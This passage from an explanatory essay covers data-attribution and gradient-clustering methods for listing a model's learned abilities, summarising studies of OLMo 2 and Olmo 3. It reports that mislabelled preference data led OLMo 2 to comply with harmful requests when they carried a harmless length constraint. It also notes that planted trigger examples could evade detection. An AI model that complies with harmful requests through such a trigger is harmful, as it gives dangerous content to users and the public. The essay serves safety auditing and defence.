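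The falls are also weaker evidence than the rises, because almost any damage to a model makes it less likely to produce a well-formed list. At high steering strengths, the model became incoherent when steered away from yes-or-no answers, and replied only "Okay." when steered away from asking for missing input. Steering in random directions of the same size would show how much of the fall comes from damage, but Rosser's results table doesn't include that comparison.

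Coherence did not predict how well an atom steered. The atom with the largest effect, for bulleted lists, ranked 41st in coherence, so looking only at the most coherent atoms would have missed it. Low coherence is the main reason for setting aside the 457 atoms below the threshold, so this result makes them harder to dismiss.

Rosser lists other limits. The training data consists of instructions, so the atoms recover types of task but not finer preferences. The compression in step 2 loses information, 5,000 examples may not cover rare behaviours, and the tests measure formatting more than deeper changes. One could add that most entries would not surprise anyone who had skimmed the data. The method takes only about 25 minutes, but a language model that read the 5,000 examples could probably have listed the same tasks.

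### Comparing replies before and after training

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did find something surprising when they studied the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 before and after a stage of fine-tuning called direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, making the accepted reply more probable relative to the rejected one. OLMo 2's data had 378,341 such pairs. For each prompt, Ai2 sampled replies from a pool of 20 language models and had another model grade them. The best-graded reply became the accepted one, and a random choice from the rest became the rejected one.

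Xiao and Aranguri took a random sample of prompts that real users had sent to chatbots and collected replies to each from the model before and after DPO. They ran both replies through the earlier model, averaged its activations over each reply, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a direction describing how DPO changed the response to that prompt. They did the same for a sample of training pairs, subtracting the activations for the rejected reply from those for the accepted one, to get the direction in which each pair should push the model.

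They then built a matrix of cosine similarities between the two directions, with a row for every prompt and a column for every training pair. A clustering program reordered the matrix to put similar rows and similar columns next to each other. This produced blocks of high values, each linking a group of prompts whose replies had changed in the same way to a group of training pairs that pushed in that direction. Their example started from 350 prompts and 350 pairs.

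One block linked ordinary questions to training pairs in which the accepted reply had bold headings. Another linked greetings such as "hello" to pairs in which the accepted reply was longer. Separate measurements confirmed that after DPO the model used about six times as many bold markers, and that its replies to short greetings grew from about 20 tokens to 34.

A third block contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the model had refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. The linked training pairs were mistakes in the data, where the accepted reply complied with a harmful request and the rejected reply refused. Xiao and Aranguri noticed that some of these prompts combined the harmful request with a harmless constraint, such as "no more than 50 words". They tested 120 such prompts, with 100 replies to each. Before DPO, the model almost never complied, with or without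 the constraint. After DPO, it still refused most of the time without the constraint, but gave harmful replies 7.6 per cent of the time with it. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the figure was 25 per cent.

Standard safety tests would not find this because they put harmful requests to a model on their own. Xiao and Aranguri drew eight more samples of 500 prompts and 500 pairs and kept finding the same blocks. When they applied the method to the smaller Olmo 3, they found a block of harmful role-play prompts. The rate of harmful replies to those prompts rose from 39 per cent before DPO to 70 per cent after it. The clustering had picked out those prompts because their replies had changed, so the average rise across all role-play prompts may be smaller.

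### Whether the linked data caused the behaviour

Once Xiao and Aranguri knew what to look for, they could use ordinary attribution. They generated 150 new prompts that triggered the behaviour, averaged the directions of change, and ranked all 378,341 training pairs by their similarity to the average. They then altered the data and repeated the DPO training. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies.

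| Change to the training data | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6 |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.7 |
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.9 |
| Swap accepted and rejected replies in 30,000 random pairs | 5.0 |
| Swap them in the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.7 |
| Remove every pair involving four over-represented source models | 1.2 |

Xiao and Aranguri report these last three successes as reductions of 63, 78 and 85 per cent. Removing the top-ranked pairs gives the clearest evidence, because removing random pairs had little effect and the model kept its scores on tests of maths and following instructions. Swapping replies is harder to interpret because it lowered the rate even for random pairs, probably by weakening the preference training in general. It also lowered the maths score from 72.5 to about 68 per cent.

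The change that gave the 85 per cent reduction removed at least a quarter of all the pairs, compared with 8 per cent in the other experiments, because those four source models had written 92,622 of the accepted replies. Harmful replies were almost absent before DPO, so removing a random quarter of the pairs might also have lowered the rate.

The ranking did not always do better than other methods either. When Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs, it led to 5.1 per cent harmful replies, compared with 3.8 per cent for the gradient-based method LESS and 3.5 per cent for a language model that rated each reply for toxicity. When they removed 30,000 pairs, the ranking did best, and it took less than a tenth of the compute that LESS did.

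### What a complete list would require

These results show that one can find abilities and behaviours without naming them first. A complete list would require, among other things, a far larger sample. Rosser's sample had 5,000 examples, while Olmo 3's pretraining corpus has 1.26 billion distinct documents, about 250,000 times as many. If an ability depended on 1,000 of those documents, a random sample of 5,000 would have about one chance in 250 of including any of them. Collecting 100 of them, the number behind a typical atom, would take a sample of about 126 million documents.

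A theory by Michaud and colleagues suggests how long the list might be. They assume that the kth most useful skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^1.083, an exponent they derived from how the loss of Pythia models falls with size. Taken literally, the 400 most useful skills would cover about 42 per cent of predictions, and the first million about 70 per cent. The millionth skill would help with one prediction in 40 million. It would come up about 150,000 times in Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens, which may be often enough for a model to learn it, but a sample of 10,000 tokens would almost certainly not contain it. The theory is speculative, and the sizes of the groups they found fit the predicted exponent only roughly. But with any long-tailed distribution, a small sample would miss many rare skills that the model may have learned.

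More computing power would help with this. Chang and colleagues have already stored compressed gradients for 365 million documents, and storing 6,800 numbers for each document in Olmo 3's corpus would take about 34 terabytes. The other obstacles would remain even if every document were included.

#### Text the model has already learned

A document's gradient shows how training on it would still change the model. If the model gives the right token a probability p, the push on that token's score (the value from which the model computes the probability) is 1 − p. The push is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. So the better a model has learned an ability, the less the text that taught it shows up in the finished model's gradients.

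Michaud and colleagues deliberately chose tokens that the model predicted well. Such tokens have small gradients, so the researchers scaled every gradient to the same length. The resulting groups were coherent, which shows that even a small gradient can point in an informative direction. However, scaling also enlarges whatever else is left in the gradient, such as the effect of an unusual word nearby.

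Scaling cannot help when the gradient is zero. In the earlier example of the numbers 1, 2 and 6, the slopes at the final estimate of 3 were 2, 1 and −3. They add up to zero, as they must at a minimum, but each is nonzero because the numbers differ. If all three numbers had been 3, every slope would be zero, and the gradients would contain no trace of the value the model had learned. An ability that most of a corpus supports could be hard to see for the same reason. Gradients from copies of the model saved during training would show more, but each copy would need its own pass over the data.

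#### Abilities with no group of their own

Clustering assumes that an ability corresponds to a group of similar documents. The induction heads studied by Chen and colleagues are a counterexample. The heads kept developing when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the training samples during a stretch of training. Models that had lost the most influential samples eventually reached about the same induction scores as models that had them. Those samples affected how soon the heads appeared, but almost any text could eventually produce the heads.

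Even if a program found the most influential samples, a person reading them would probably not guess the ability. In Chen and colleagues' study, those samples included LaTeX, XML, database records and strings of meaningless repeated letters. The natural label is "markup and junk", which gives no hint of induction heads. The researchers could see the connection only because they started from the mechanism.

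Abilities that come from a combination of documents raise the same difficulty. A model that learned chemistry from one group of documents and the layout of patent applications from another may be able to draft a chemical patent, but a reader wouldn't infer this from either group alone. Listing such abilities would mean considering combinations of atoms, and 500 atoms form 124,750 pairs.

#### Behaviour that needs the right prompt

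Xiao and Aranguri's method can only show changes in the replies to the prompts they sampled. They were lucky that their collection of user prompts included harmful requests with a length limit. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers a behaviour, a sample of 350 has about a 3 per cent chance of including one. If the model responds to such a prompt with the behaviour only 7 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing it in a single set of replies is about 0.2 per cent.

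Grouping training examples directly, as Rosser did, doesn't depend on prompts. Examples that teach a model to misbehave after a particular phrase could form an atom even if no tester ever typed the phrase. But each of Rosser's atoms needed a fair number of similar examples, so a few planted ones could be absorbed into a broader atom.

#### Labels

Every method here ends with a person reading examples and deciding what they have in common. Reading the top 20 examples for each of Rosser's 500 atoms would mean 10,000 readings, twice as many as the dataset's 5,000 examples. The method would save more reading on a larger corpus, and a language model could do the reading, though Xiao and Aranguri leave the automatic detection of worrying clusters to future work.

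A label also describes the training data rather than the model's abilities. An atom for arithmetic shows that arithmetic examples push the model in a common direction, but someone would have to test separately whether the model can add six-digit numbers.

The number of entries also depends on the settings. Rosser asked for 500 atoms and got five for code, and a different setting could have produced one or twenty. Michaud and colleagues tried many numbers of groups because they could not know the right one in advance. So it is unclear what a complete list would contain unless someone first decides how finely to divide abilities.

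#### Checking for gaps

Nobody has a full list of a model's abilities to compare the results with, so it is hard to measure how many are missing. Xiao and Aranguri say their clusters are only the most prominent ones they could identify. They don't estimate how many others there are, and neither does Rosser.

Researchers could partly check the method by planting abilities in the training data and counting how many it recovers. Rosser cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which clustering gradients recovered known groups of examples almost perfectly. But Rosser and Lee's filtering experiments suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones.

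Another option is to compare two methods, much as ecologists estimate fish populations. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch is marked. If half of it is, the first catch was probably about half of the population. Here the autoencoder's features could be the first catch and Gordon and colleagues' clusters the second. Half the clusters matched a feature, which would suggest that the autoencoder had found about half of the patterns. This assumes that the methods are independent, but both probably favour common patterns, which would inflate the overlap and make the true share lower than half. The features also came from a larger model than the clusters, so the estimate is very rough even for patterns of this simple kind.

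### What a partial list is good for

A list doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Hand-written tests also leave out whatever their writers did not imagine, and clustering can catch some of what they miss because its gaps are different. For example, Xiao and Aranguri found a safety flaw in OLMo 2 without looking for it: a user could trigger the flaw just by asking for a short answer. They then wrote prompts to measure it. Once a finding has been turned into an ordinary test in this way, one can trace the behaviour as usual.

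It is less clear how much attribution contributed. Xiao and Aranguri could have compared the model's replies before and after DPO, grouped the changes, and perhaps noticed the same flaw without using any training data. They did learn from the training data that mislabelled pairs were pushing the model towards compliance, which gave them something to fix. Pretraining has no earlier working model to compare with, so finding abilities would depend more on the data, and the lists produced so far for pretrained models consist mostly of small patterns in text.

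A partial list is much worse at showing that something is absent. If an auditor ran the same clustering on another model and found only bold headings and longer greetings, that model might still comply with harmful requests under some condition missing from the sampled prompts.
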